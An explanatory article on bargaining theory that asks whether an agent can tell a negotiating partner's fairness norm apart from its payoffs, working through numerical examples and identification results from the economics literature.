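# Telling a bargaining partner's fairness norm apart from its payoffs

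## What does it mean to infer a partner's fairness norm from its bargaining?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory about parties who can all gain from an agreement but would each prefer a different one. A union and an employer both lose from a strike, but every extra dollar of wages comes out of profits. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing the fair agreement, and the rules often conflict. A negotiator may follow one of them, knowingly or not. A counterpart who wants to respect that negotiator's idea of fairness has to infer the rule, mainly from how the negotiator bargains.

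An agent and its partner talk about how to divide 90 units of some good, and the partner settles for 30. The partner might think a third is its fair share. The agent would see the same deal if the partner instead thought both sides should benefit equally, and 30 units did as much for the partner as 60 do for the agent.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the standard model. It describes a negotiation using only the set of payoff pairs the parties can reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. Together these make up a bargaining problem. Each party's payoff at the disagreement point is its disagreement payoff, which usually depends on its outside option, the alternative it can turn to if talks fail, such as another buyer.

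The payoffs are utilities, numbers for how much a party wants an outcome. Nash took them from choices under risk. If someone is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing, then the Buick's utility is halfway between the other two. If a function u describes a person's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so the choices don't determine the zero or the size of the unit. The size of the unit is the utility scale, and whether it is a fact about a person at all is disputed. The parties can also agree to choose between two deals by lottery, so any average of two reachable payoff pairs is itself reachable.

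In the simplest version of the example, each party values every unit at 1 and gets nothing without a deal. The reachable payoff pairs then fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (90, 0) and (0, 90). The ideal point pairs the most each party could get while the other still receives at least its disagreement payoff. Here it is (90, 90), which no agreement can deliver, but it serves as a benchmark for what each side could have hoped for.

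### Four rules for a fair split

A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns an agreement to every bargaining problem. Write x₁ and x₂ for the payoffs of agent and partner, d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs, and m₁ and m₂ for the two halves of the ideal point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys these four among others:

- Nash solution: maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), the product of the two gains over disagreement.
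- Egalitarian solution: take the best agreement at which x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂, so that both gain equally.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: take the best agreement at which (x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂), so that both get the same fraction of their largest possible gain.
- Utilitarian solution: maximise x₁ + x₂.

On the plain pie of 90, all four solutions allow 45/45. The product of the payoffs there is 45 × 45 = 2,025, against 60 × 30 = 1,800 at the split the partner accepted. Equal gains mean 45 each, and so do equal fractions of the ideal payoff, since that payoff is 90 for both sides. The utilitarian solution equally permits 60/30 or 90/0, because the sum is 90 however the parties cut the pie. Theorists who want a single answer from it have to add a tie-breaker, such as the midpoint.

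The rules agree because the example is symmetric. They disagree in Nash's barter example, where Bill and Jack swap belongings that they value differently. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, has Bill give a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. With the same values, the egalitarian solution has Jack keep the knife with probability 7/8, so each man gains 6.75. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is close to Nash's, with gains of about 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. A utilitarian would let Bill keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, for gains of 14 and 4. If Jack held out for more than Nash's solution gives him, he might be following any of several principles.

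The rules depend on different features of the problem. The table gives the partner's share of the 90 units under each rule, first in the plain problem and then after one change at a time.

| Solution | Plain problem | Utility scale: the partner's utility per unit doubles | Ideal point: the partner can take at most 60 units | Disagreement point: the agent has an outside option worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
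| Nash | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Egalitarian | 45 | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Utilitarian | any share | 90 | any share up to 60 | any share |

Doubling the partner's utility scale doesn't change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky split. Because each unit now adds more to the partner's utility, the egalitarian solution gives the partner fewer units, while the utilitarian solution gives it all of them. Capping what the partner can take affects only the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, as long as the deals the other rules would choose remain available. The agent's outside option of 20 shifts every split except the utilitarian one by the same amount, because the agent first recovers its 20 and the two then halve the remaining 70. The utilitarian solution doesn't depend on disagreement payoffs, so it can select a deal that leaves one party worse off than walking away.

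### The axioms behind the rules

Each of the first three solutions is the only one that satisfies its own short list of requirements, or axioms. All three lists include some form of efficiency (the parties do not pass up a deal that is better for both) and symmetry (if the problem looks the same from both sides, so does the outcome), and the disputes are about the remaining axioms.

Nash added two more axioms. Scale invariance means that the deal does not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the parties would choose some deal from a large set, they still choose it after other deals drop out. Together, the axioms leave only the product rule. To prove this, scale invariance lets us choose units so that the deal with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No reachable pair can then add up to more than 2, because if one did,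 some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric one whose edge is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1), and by independence it is still the choice once the extra deals are removed.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom: if new deals become possible and the other side's ideal payoff stays the same, a party should not end up with less. Nash's rule violates this axiom. In the capped pie example, where the partner can take at most 60 units, the Nash solution still gives it 45, because nobody would have agreed to more than 60 anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 36, because the cap lowers its best possible payoff. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in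 large worlds*, thinks that a deal nobody would have signed should not affect what is fair. He finds independence appealing and disagrees that a better best-case payoff entitles a party to more. Many theorists take the opposite view, and the mathematics does not settle the question.

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) characterises the egalitarian solution using a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which nobody loses when the set of possible deals grows. The solution is not scale invariant, because equalising gains requires comparing a unit of the agent's utility with a unit of the partner's. As Kıbrıs points out, the egalitarian rule therefore treats payoffs as more than a record of each party's preferences. The utilitarian rule also requires comparing units of utility between the parties.

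Without symmetry, Nash's remaining axioms allow a family of weighted norms, each of which maximises (x₁ − d₁)^w (x₂ − d₂)^(1−w) for some fixed w between 0 and 1. With w = 2/3 and the plain pie, the agent gets 60 and the partner gets 30.

### The inference task

Kıbrıs distinguishes two common readings of a bargaining solution. Nash meant his as a description of what rational bargainers end up doing, while others use the same formulas as advice, the way an arbitrator might. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), which models how an AI developer and a firm that adapts its model might share revenue, takes the second view and calls the solutions normative. A fairness norm here is a bit of both, because the partner uses it as a standard for judging deals and the other agent uses it as a hypothesis about what the partner will offer and accept.

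The agent knows its own payoffs and sees the partner's offers and refusals, as well as the agreements they reach. It does not see the partner's utilities, and it may not know the partner's outside option. The agent wants to infer the partner's norm, meaning the whole rule, from what it sees, because a single agreement shows only what the rule gives for one problem and the next negotiation will be a different problem.

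Even a refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose the partner rejected 20 units and later accepted 30. It may have thought 20 was unfair, or it may have had an offer of 25 from someone else. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Nash's model, because he assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes and preferences.

One drawback of modelling the norm as a bargaining solution is that all four solutions depend only on payoffs. Two negotiations with the same reachable payoffs and the same disagreement point therefore count as the same problem, however different they are in substance. Critics have long objected to this. A partner may believe that whoever baked the pie deserves more of it, which is an ordinary idea of fairness, but the model can express it only crudely, as a weight.

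Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems can reach mutually beneficial outcomes with people and with each other, care about inferring a partner's fairness norm because good intentions on both sides do not guarantee a deal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) imagine two companies that separately train negotiating systems, each to follow a reasonable norm. In their simplest game, one joint outcome has the higher total payoff and the other gives the worse-off player more. If the agents hold out for different outcomes, both get nothing. The researchers propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on the partner, but their agents know the partner's payoffs from the start, which they concede may be unrealistic.

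### When data cannot decide

Without that knowledge, the agent might not be able to learn the norm even from a very long record. Statisticians and economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition for statistical models: a parameter is identifiable if no two of its values produce the same probability distribution of the data. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data are observationally equivalent, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A quantity is weakly identified if unlimited data would determine it but realistic amounts barely constrain it.

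Manski's *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life* gives the example of watching a person and their image in a mirror move almost simultaneously. The image might cause the person to move, the person might cause the image to move, or both might respond to something else. All three explanations predict the same movements, so watching more of them doesn't help you tell which is right. You can tell only by using separate knowledge of how mirrors work.

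The partner who settles for 30 can leave the agent in the same position. Suppose one explanation pairs an egalitarian norm with a utility of 2 per unit, and the other pairs the weighted norm (w = 2/3) with a utility of 1 per unit. Both predict 30 units out of 90 and 40 out of 120. They agree for any amount of this good and any outside options, as long as there is still something to gain from a deal. The agent therefore couldn't learn which explanation is right from more negotiations over the same good.

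The distinction can still matter a great deal. Suppose the next negotiation is over 90 units of another good, which both parties value at 1 per unit. The egalitarian partner now thinks 45 is fair, while the partner with the weighted norm again thinks 30 is. An agent that has guessed wrong will either give away 15 units more than it needed to or make an offer that its partner finds insulting.

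## How can a difference in payoffs look like a difference in norm?

A partner who takes 30 of the 90 units may have an unusual fairness norm or unusual payoffs. Suppose the agent values each unit at 1 and gets nothing if the talks fail. Then at least four combinations of a norm and payoffs for the partner lead to the same split.

### Four ways to arrive at 30

- Double value: the partner has an egalitarian norm and can resell the good at a high price, so each unit is worth 2 to it. At 60/30 the agent gains 60 and the partner gains 2 × 30 = 60.
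- Feared loss: each unit is worth 1 to the partner, but it loses 30 if the talks fail, because it must then pay a penalty to a customer. With 30 units it is 60 better off than without a deal, and so is the agent. The norm could be egalitarian or Nash, since the product of the gains is 60 × 60 = 3,600 here and only 45 × 75 = 3,375 at an even split.
- Limited use: the partner has a Kalai–Smorodinsky norm and storage for only 45 units. The most the two sides could gain is 90 and 45, and at 60/30 each gets two thirds of that.
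- Weighted norm: the partner's payoffs are ordinary, but its norm counts the agent's gains against its own at two to one. The weighted Nash solution with w = 2/3 selects 60/30, and so does a rule that makes the agent's gain twice the partner's.

The table gives the partner's share under each norm, for each set of payoffs.

| Partner's payoffs | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian | Weighted Nash (w = 2/3) |
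|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 45 | 45 | 45 | any share | 30 |
| Each unit is worth 2 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 90 | 30 |
| Loses 30 if talks fail | 30 | 30 | 38.6 | any share | 10 |
| No use for more than 45 units | 45 | 45 | 30 | any share up to 45 | 30 |

The number 30 appears seven times. A utilitarian partner that values units the same way the agent does would also accept 30, because it doesn't care how the two of them divide the units.

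Infinitely many combinations of norm and payoffs also fit the same split. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to the partner, its disagreement payoff is d, and its norm is a weighted Nash solution with weight w on the agent's gains. The partner then gets d plus a fraction 1 − w of the remaining 90 − d, which comes to 30 whenever d = 90 − 60/w. With equal weights, d is −30, which is the feared loss. With w = 2/3, d is 0, and with w = 3/4, it is 10. The same split therefore fits a partner that would suffer if the talks failed, one that would lose nothing, and one with an offer of 10 from somebody else. The agent has one equation and two unknowns, d and w. Observing more splits may not help, because *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) proves that several of the standard norms can remain observationally equivalent when utilities are unknown.

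### The utility scale

The partner's utility scale affects what it considers a fair split only if its norm compares its gains with the agent's. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both do this, but when the partner values the good more, the egalitarian solution gives it a smaller share and the utilitarian solution gives it a larger one. So even if the agent learned that the partner valued the good twice as much, it would not know whether to offer more or less without also knowing the partner's norm.

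Kıbrıs gives a version of the double-value case in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the candidate will charge on EU goods. The candidate wants a high tariff and the EU wants a low one. If the tariff matters twice as much to the EU, the egalitarian solution sets it at two thirds of the maximum, so the EU gets only a third of what is at stake. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions set it at half. Someone who saw the EU accept two thirds of the maximum might well conclude that it believed in favouring the smaller party.

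Some theorists treat utility as willingness to pay, measured on a scale common to both sides. Rachmilevitch (2012) argues in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that, on this view, scale invariance is a principle of justice, under which your share should not depend on how intensely the other side wants the pie. A partner with a Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky norm follows this principle, so the scale of its utility cannot explain why it settled for 30.

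A partner's scale can differ for reasons unrelated to how strongly it feels. Rachmilevitch gives the example of a risk that each party will lose its share after bargaining. If the partner had a 50% chance of losing its share, each unit would be worth half as much to it, and an egalitarian norm would now call for giving it 60 units. The partner would look greedy to an agent that didn't know about the risk.

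### The disagreement payoff

A change in the disagreement payoff affects the outcome under more of the norms. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2024) note that under all the major solutions, a rise in a party's disagreement payoff shifts the outcome in its favour, or at least not against it. They add that two parties can know each other very well and still not know each other's outside options.

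The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less sensitive to the partner's feared loss than the Nash and egalitarian solutions are. The agent can gain at most 90, the whole pie, while the partner could gain 120 by getting the whole pie and avoiding the loss. If the partner gets 38.6 units, each side has about 57% of its largest possible gain. This assumes that nobody's share can be negative. If the partner could hand over the whole pie and also pay the agent up to 30, the agent's largest gain would also be 120, and the partner's Kalai–Smorodinsky share would be 30, the same as under the other two solutions. To interpret the split, the agent therefore needs to know which deals the partner thought were possible.

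How the loss would come about also matters. Van Damme and Lang mention the outside option principle, under which an alternative has no influence if the threat to use it is not credible. If the partner owes the penalty only when it walks out, it can avoid the loss by continuing to negotiate, so the penalty is no reason to accept less than 45. If the talks might collapse by themselves, the partner has to take the penalty into account, and accepting 30 makes sense.

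A partner that only wanted the best terms would also have a reason to hide the loss. Van Damme and Lang show that if each party's disagreement payoff is private and unrelated to the other's, a bargaining procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement cannot make a party's expected payoff depend on its own disagreement payoff. If a deal is certain, the party will never receive its disagreement payoff, so it would claim whichever one earned the best terms. The feared-loss explanation is therefore more plausible if the partner applies its norm honestly or if talks sometimes fail.

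### The ideal point

Of the four standard solutions, only Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on the ideal point. Rachmilevitch discusses another norm that does, the equal-loss solution, which selects the best agreement at which both parties fall equally far short of their ideal payoffs. The idea behind it is that fairness means equal sacrifice.

A partner with the equal-loss norm and storage for 60 units would also settle for 30. It would then be 30 short of its ideal payoff of 60, and the agent would be 30 short of its own ideal of 90. An agent that knew its partner's storage was limited, but not by how much, could not tell whether the partner's norm was equal loss with room for 60 units or Kalai–Smorodinsky with room for 45.

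### Diminishing returns

So far every unit the partner can use has been worth the same to it. In another of Kıbrıs's tariff scenarios, the candidate country's utility is the square root of the tariff, so each increase is worth less to it than the last. This makes the candidate more risk-averse than the EU, and the Nash solution gives it a third of what is at stake instead of half.

The same thing happens with the pie. If the partner's utility from y units is √y and it follows the Nash norm, it maximises (90 − y)√y, which is largest at y = 30. This requires no outside option or storage limit, and the norm treats both sides alike.

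The result is hard to tell apart from a weighted norm. With w = 2/3 and a utility of 1 per unit, the weighted Nash solution maximises (90 − y)^(2/3) y^(1/3), which is the previous expression raised to the power 2/3. As long as neither side gains or loses anything if bargaining fails, the two partners will want the same share of a pie of any size. Unlike the size of the unit, diminishing returns affect choices under risk, so the agent could in principle learn about them from the gambles its partner takes.

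### Mistaking payoffs for a norm

Labour economists face a similar problem when they model wages as a weighted Nash bargain between a worker and a firm. According to *Wage bargaining with on-the-job search*, a study of wages in France, most such models ignore competition between employers and attribute everything the worker gains to bargaining power.

Suppose a worker gets 60 out of 90. If the worker has nothing to fall back on, this split implies that the worker's bargaining weight is 2/3. If another firm has offered 30, equal weights produce the same split, because the worker gets the 30 plus half of the remaining 60. The French study estimated a model with both factors and found that competition between employers did more than bargaining power to raise wages above the least that workers would accept.

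Even a real two-to-one weight may not reflect an idea of fairness. Treutlein points out that in a standard model where the parties take turns making offers, a party's bargaining power depends on its patience. If the partner discounts the future at twice the agent's rate and offers come quickly, the partner gets about a third of the pie. An agent that took this share for a belief about fairness would again mistake a feature of the partner's payoffs for its norm.

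The mistake may go unnoticed until the partner's circumstances change. Suppose the partner has a Nash norm and fears a loss of 30, but the agent thinks it has a weighted norm and will always be content with a third. Then the customer waives the penalty. The partner's norm hasn't changed, but it now calls for 45, so the partner turns down the usual 30. To the agent, the partner seems to have abandoned its norm.

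The double-value and limited-use explanations predict the same jump to 45 after different events. Under the double-value explanation, it happens when the resale price falls until a unit is worth 1 to the partner, and under the limited-use explanation, when the partner finds room for all 90 units. If the partner has the weighted norm and ordinary payoffs, its payoffs have no unusual feature to remove, so it would still consider 30 fair.

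An agent that interprets a partner's move as breaking a principle may retaliate. Stastny and colleagues observed a related error in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both players to move together and benefit one of them more. The other player can make up for this by occasionally taking a different coin alone, and a norm that penalizes inequality would allow this. Some agents classified moves that served an impartial norm as defection and punished them, even though they had exact information about each other's payoffs.

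### Mistaking a norm for payoffs

The opposite mistake can lead an agent to exploit its partner. Suppose the partner has ordinary payoffs and the weighted norm, but the agent believes the partner has a Nash norm and fears a loss of 30 if they fail to agree. The agent then thinks failure would leave the partner 60 worse off than the deal would, when the true difference is 30. If the agent bargains hard, it may demand nearly the whole pie, expecting the partner to accept almost anything to avoid the penalty, but the partner faces no penalty and can walk away.

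A more generous agent might offer to cover the penalty and expect the partner to ask for 45 from then on. But the partner never faced that penalty and would still consider 30 fair.

An agent that wrongly believes its partner values each unit at 2 can also make bad decisions outside the negotiation. Suppose the agent has ten spare units and wants to give them to whoever would benefit most. It would choose the partner over someone who values each unit at 1.5. But the partner values each unit at only 1, and it demanded little in the negotiation because of its norm.

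## Can observed agreements alone reveal the norm?

An agent that has misread its partner may not discover the mistake by watching the partner for longer. Economists have found that a record of agreements reveals surprisingly little to someone who sees the size of each pie and each side's share, but not the utilities. Even an agent that knows all its own payoffs, and knows that neither side gets anything without a deal, could watch a partner take a third of every pie for years without learning which of four norms the partner follows.

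### Unknown disagreement payoffs

Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011), in *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, asked whether any pattern of agreements could show that two parties are not following the Nash solution. They imagined an observer with ideal data, who knows whether the parties agree and exactly how much each gets for every size of pie and every set of circumstances. The observer doesn't know the utilities or the disagreement payoffs, and the disagreement payoffs may vary with the pie and the circumstances in any way.

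Their first proposition is that every possible pattern fits the Nash solution. The proof is short:

1. Choose any increasing utility function for each party.
2. For every pie that the parties divided, set each party's disagreement payoff equal to the utility of the share it got. Any other division then gives one of them less than it would get by walking away. Only the observed division is acceptable to both, so the Nash solution selects it.
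3. For every pie that they failed to divide, set each party's disagreement payoff above its utility from the whole pie, so that no deal could attract either of them.

If the partner settles for 30 of 90 units, the observer would suppose that the agent could have got 60 elsewhere and the partner 30.

As Chiappori and colleagues point out, the proof works for any solution that never leaves a party worse off than it would be without a deal, so it does not depend on the product of the gains. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions qualify, as does a utilitarian norm that considers only deals at least as good for both sides as walking away. The choice of utilities in the first step was also arbitrary, so an observer can learn nothing about them from the agreements either. Already knowing both utility functions would not help the observer identify the norm.

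The argument does not need the proof's contrived-looking disagreement payoffs, which imply that nobody ever gains from a deal. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to both sides, and without a deal the agent would get 50 and the partner 20. Each side then gains 10 from a 60/30 split, and the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all select it. Disagreement payoffs set 10 below each side's share give the same result for any division in which both sides get more than 10.

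The agent knows its own disagreement payoff, which an outside observer does not, but this doesn't help it identify the norm if the partner's disagreement payoff can change from one negotiation to the next. Suppose the agent gets nothing without a deal, each unit is again worth 1 to both sides, and the partner takes 30 out of 90, then 80 out of 100, then 10 out of 60. The partner could be following the Nash norm throughout, with disagreement payoffs of −30, 60 and −40, even though its behavior seems erratic. In general, a partner that takes s units out of P fits the Nash norm if its disagreement payoff is 2s − P.

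Other norms fit the same deals if the disagreement payoffs are different. Assuming no share can be negative, a Kalai–Smorodinsky norm fits the 60/30 deal only if the partner expects to lose 90 without an agreement. The agent then gains 60 of a possible 90 and the partner gains 120 of a possible 180, so each receives two thirds of its maximum gain.

The same problem arises in other kinds of data. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, studied finite sets of decisions in which two people choose bundles of goods together. If the observer knows nothing about what each person would consume without an agreement, Nash bargaining predicts only that the choices are efficient. An essay that González Gómez wrote with Andrés Carvajal, included in *Three essays on Bargaining* (González Gómez, 2012), concluded that no finite record of divided pies could refute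 the Nash solution if disagreement utilities were unobserved and unrestricted. The published version, *On refutability of the Nash bargaining solution* (Carvajal and González, 2014), develops tests under various assumptions about those utilities.

An assumption like this is usually reasonable. Few partners have an outside option that jumps from −30 to 60 and then to −40, and an agent that can fit the Nash norm to the agreements only by assuming those values has more reason to doubt the norm. So suppose instead that the disagreement payoffs stay the same.

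### Fixed disagreement payoffs

Chambers and Echenique made this assumption in their first theorem. The parties divide a sum of money several times, and both always get zero if they fail to agree. The observer sees a finite list of divisions. The utilities are unknown, but each of them must meet four conditions:

- More money is always better.
- Each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before.
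- No money gives zero utility.
- Utility rises infinitely steeply at zero, so that it is never best to leave a party with nothing.

Under these conditions, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions fit exactly the same records. In these records, whenever one party gets more in one deal than in another, the other party does too, and neither gets zero unless both do. A partner that took 30 out of 90 and then 25 out of 100 would break the first condition, as would one that took 30 out of 90 one month and 45 out of 90 the next. But either record would count against all three norms, so the agent couldn't use it to choose among them.

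These norms make the two parties' shares rise together as the pie grows. The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal utility, so if one party's utility goes up, the other's must too. Under the utilitarian solution, an extra unit must be worth the same to both parties, because otherwise moving a unit from one to the other would increase the sum of their utilities. If the pie grows, at least one party gets more, and an extra unit is then worth less to that party. It must therefore be worth less to the other party too, so the other party must also have more. A similar argument applies to the Nash solution.

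The harder part is to show that any record of this kind fits all three norms. Chambers and Echenique do this by constructing utilities such that, at every observed deal, both parties have the same utility and one more unit would add the same utility for each. Equal utility makes the deal egalitarian, and equal added utility makes it utilitarian. Together they also make it a Nash deal, because the Nash solution requires that one more unit would increase both parties' gains by the same proportion.

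Consider a record with two deals, 60/30 and 80/40. The construction starts from the larger deal and works down:

1. At 80/40, let one more unit be worth 1 to each party. At 60/30, let it be worth 4 to each.
2. Between the two deals, the agent gets 20 more units, each worth between 1 and 4, so its utility could rise by anything between 20 and 80. The partner gets 10 more units, so its utility could rise by anything between 10 and 40. These ranges overlap, so give both parties a rise of 30. If they hadn't overlapped, a larger number than 4 in the first step would have made them do so.
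3. Below the smaller deal, every unit is worth more than 4. The agent's first 60 units are therefore worth more than 240 in total, and the partner's first 30 are worth more than 120. Let both totals be 300.

Both parties then have a utility of 300 at 60/30 and 330 at 80/40. With a longer record, the observer would repeat the second step for each deal.

The same utilities work for all three norms, so the agent can't choose between the norms by asking which one requires more plausible utilities. An anonymous referee showed Chambers and Echenique that the constructed utilities also fit a much larger class of theories. Weights don't help either, because if a utilitarian or egalitarian norm counts the partner's utility twice, the observer can halve that utility and explain the same record.

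This strong form of the result depends on the record being finite. Suppose the agent saw how the two sides divided a pie of every possible size. If their utilities were equal at every size, then as the pie grew, both utilities would have to rise at the same rate. If an extra unit were also always worth the same to both, each party would have to receive half of any increase. One set of utilities could then serve all three norms only if the parties split every pie evenly. If the partner always takes a third, different norms need different utilities, but an agent that doesn't know the utilities can't use that difference to identify the norm.

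### A family of norms

Chiappori and colleagues studied this case, in which the observer sees a complete pattern and each norm may come with its own utilities. They added exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that an observed variable affects one part of a model and not another. They assumed that each party has at least one characteristic, such as age or education, that affects only its own utility and disagreement payoff, and that neither disagreement payoff depends on the size of the pie.

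With these restrictions, observations can refute the Nash solution. The solution requires both parties to get more when the pie grows. It also limits how the two parties' characteristics can combine to determine the split. Suppose the partner's characteristic and the size of the pie change together in a way that leaves the agent's share the same. Since the agent's characteristic and share haven't changed, one more unit would still increase the agent's gain by the same proportion. The Nash solution requires this proportion to be equal for both parties, so it can't have changed for the partner either. In an example where each party's fraction of the pie follows a logistic curve, this means the formula inside the curve cannot contain the product of the two characteristics.

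But a pattern that passes these tests fits many other norms as well. Write g₁ and g₂ for the two parties' gains over disagreement. Chiappori and colleagues describe a family of solutions, each of which maximises

(δ₁g₁^γ + δ₂g₂^γ)/γ,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are positive weights and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is a utilitarian solution. At γ = 0 the formula is undefined, and a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains takes its place, which gives the weighted Nash solution. As γ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches an egalitarian solution. Any pattern of agreements that fits one member of the family also fits every other, possibly with different utilities.

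The reason is that a change in the utilities can cancel a change in the norm. For example:

- Weighted to unweighted Nash: with w = 2/3, the weighted solution maximises g₁^(2/3) g₂^(1/3). This is just the ordinary product for two parties whose gains are g₁^(2/3) and g₂^(1/3).
- Nash to utilitarian: maximising g₁g₂ is the same as maximising ln g₁ + ln g₂. A utilitarian whose members have utilities ln g₁ and ln g₂ would choose the same deal.
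- Nash to egalitarian: the Nash solution equalises the proportion by which one more unit would increase each party's gain. It therefore also equalises the inverse, the gain divided by the value of one more unit. If that ratio were each party's utility gain, the deal would be egalitarian.

The first of these means that the weight economists find when they estimate bargaining power depends on the utilities they assume. According to *Learning from a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori and Donni, 2006), an earlier version of the work, the main members of the family all satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so they do not include the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which violates that axiom.

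Knowing that the norm was Nash wouldn't be enough either. Under the same exclusion restrictions, infinitely many pairs of utilities still fit the pattern. If the partner takes a third of every pie and neither side gets anything without a deal, the agent's and partner's utilities from x units could be x and √x, or x^(2/3) and x^(1/3). Any pair of powers fits if the agent's exponent is twice the partner's and neither exponent is above 1.

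The difficulty comes from the unknown utilities, not from the family of norms. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies essentially the same family when the observer knows everyone's utility from every option. A policy maker compares pairs of options, and an algorithm has to learn what the policy maker is maximising. If one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 and 1, a utilitarian prefers the first and an egalitarian the second, so this one comparison is enough to distinguish them.

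Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, when everyone's weight is known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the algorithm must also learn the weights, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people times that logarithm. The guarantees concern how well the algorithm predicts further comparisons, and they hold even when some of the policy maker's comparisons are wrong. An agent that doesn't know its partner's utilities couldn't use this method, because it couldn't tell whether a choice was between (3, 0) and (1, 1) or between two quite different pairs.

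### When the agent knows its own payoffs

The agent is better placed than the observer in these results, because it knows its own utility, while the observer knows neither side's. The construction for the deals 60/30 and 80/40 gave the agent a utility with diminishing returns, so an agent that values every unit at 1 could reject that construction immediately.

Knowing one side's payoffs helps if the norm is known too. Chiappori and colleagues show that if the observer knows one party's utility and disagreement payoff, the Nash solution determines how the other party's gain depends on its share, except for the size of the utility unit. Their example is an employer that cares only about expected profit and bargains with a worker who dislikes risk. An economist could work out from the agreed wages how much the worker dislikes risk. Similarly, an agent that values each unit at 1 could watch its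 partner take a third of every pie and conclude that the partner's utility from x units is √x, or some multiple of it.

But this inference takes the Nash norm for granted. Under another norm, the same record implies a different utility. Suppose the agent's utility from x units is x, both disagreement payoffs are 0, and the partner takes s = P/3 from every pie of size P. At least four explanations fit:

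- Egalitarian norm, utility 2x: the agent gains P − s and the partner gains 2s. These are equal when P = 3s.
- Nash norm, utility √x: the solution maximises (P − s)√s. One more unit would increase the agent's gain by a proportion 1/(P − s) and the partner's by 1/(2s), and the two are equal when P − s = 2s, so s is again P/3.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky norm, utility x^0.369: the most each side could get is the whole pie. The agent gets two thirds of its largest possible gain. If the partner's utility is x^a, the partner gets (P/3)^a out of P^a, or (1/3)^a. This equals 2/3 when a = ln(2/3)/ln(1/3), which is about 0.369.
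- Weighted Nash norm with w = 2/3, utility x: the solution maximises (P − s)^(2/3) s^(1/3). At the maximum, (2/3)/(P − s) = (1/3)/s, which also gives P − s = 2s.

All four explanations predict that the partner takes a third of the pie, whether that is 10 out of 30, 30 out of 90 or 300 out of 900. Observing more deals over the same good, with the same disagreement payoffs, therefore doesn't help the agent tell the explanations apart. If the disagreement payoffs changed, some of the explanations would predict different splits, but the egalitarian and weighted ones would still predict the same split.

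The method for converting a Nash norm into an egalitarian one turns the second explanation into the first. If the partner's gain is √x, one more unit is worth 1/(2√x) to it. Dividing the gain by this value gives 2x. For the agent, the same calculation is x divided by 1, which leaves its utility unchanged. So even an agent that is certain of its own payoffs has no way to choose between the two explanations.

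A third is only one example, and the table shows what each norm would require of a partner that always took some other fraction of the pie.

| Partner's share of every pie | Egalitarian: partner's utility | Nash: partner's utility | Kalai–Smorodinsky: partner's utility | Weighted Nash with utility x: agent's weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3x | x^(1/3) | x^0.208 | 3/4 |
| 1/3 | 2x | x^(1/2) | x^0.369 | 2/3 |
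| 2/5 | 1.5x | x^(2/3) | x^0.557 | 3/5 |
| 1/2 | x | x | x | 1/2 |

The fraction does not have to be constant either. As long as both shares rise smoothly with the pie, an egalitarian norm can always explain the agreements, because the partner's utility from s units can be set equal to the agent's gain in the deal where the partner got s. A Nash norm can explain them too, because some utility function always makes the partner's proportional gain from one more unit match the agent's.

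The utilitarian norm is harder to fit to the partner who takes a third. One more unit is always worth 1 to the agent, so at every deal it must also be worth 1 to the partner, which makes the partner's utility from a share x equal to x plus a constant. Any split then satisfies the norm, as on the plain pie. Chambers and Echenique note that a utilitarian theory with linear utilities is untestable for this reason. Their theorem avoids the problem by requiring diminishing returns for both parties. For example, if the agent's utility from a share x were √x and the partner's were √(x/2), a utilitarian partner would take exactly a third of every pie.

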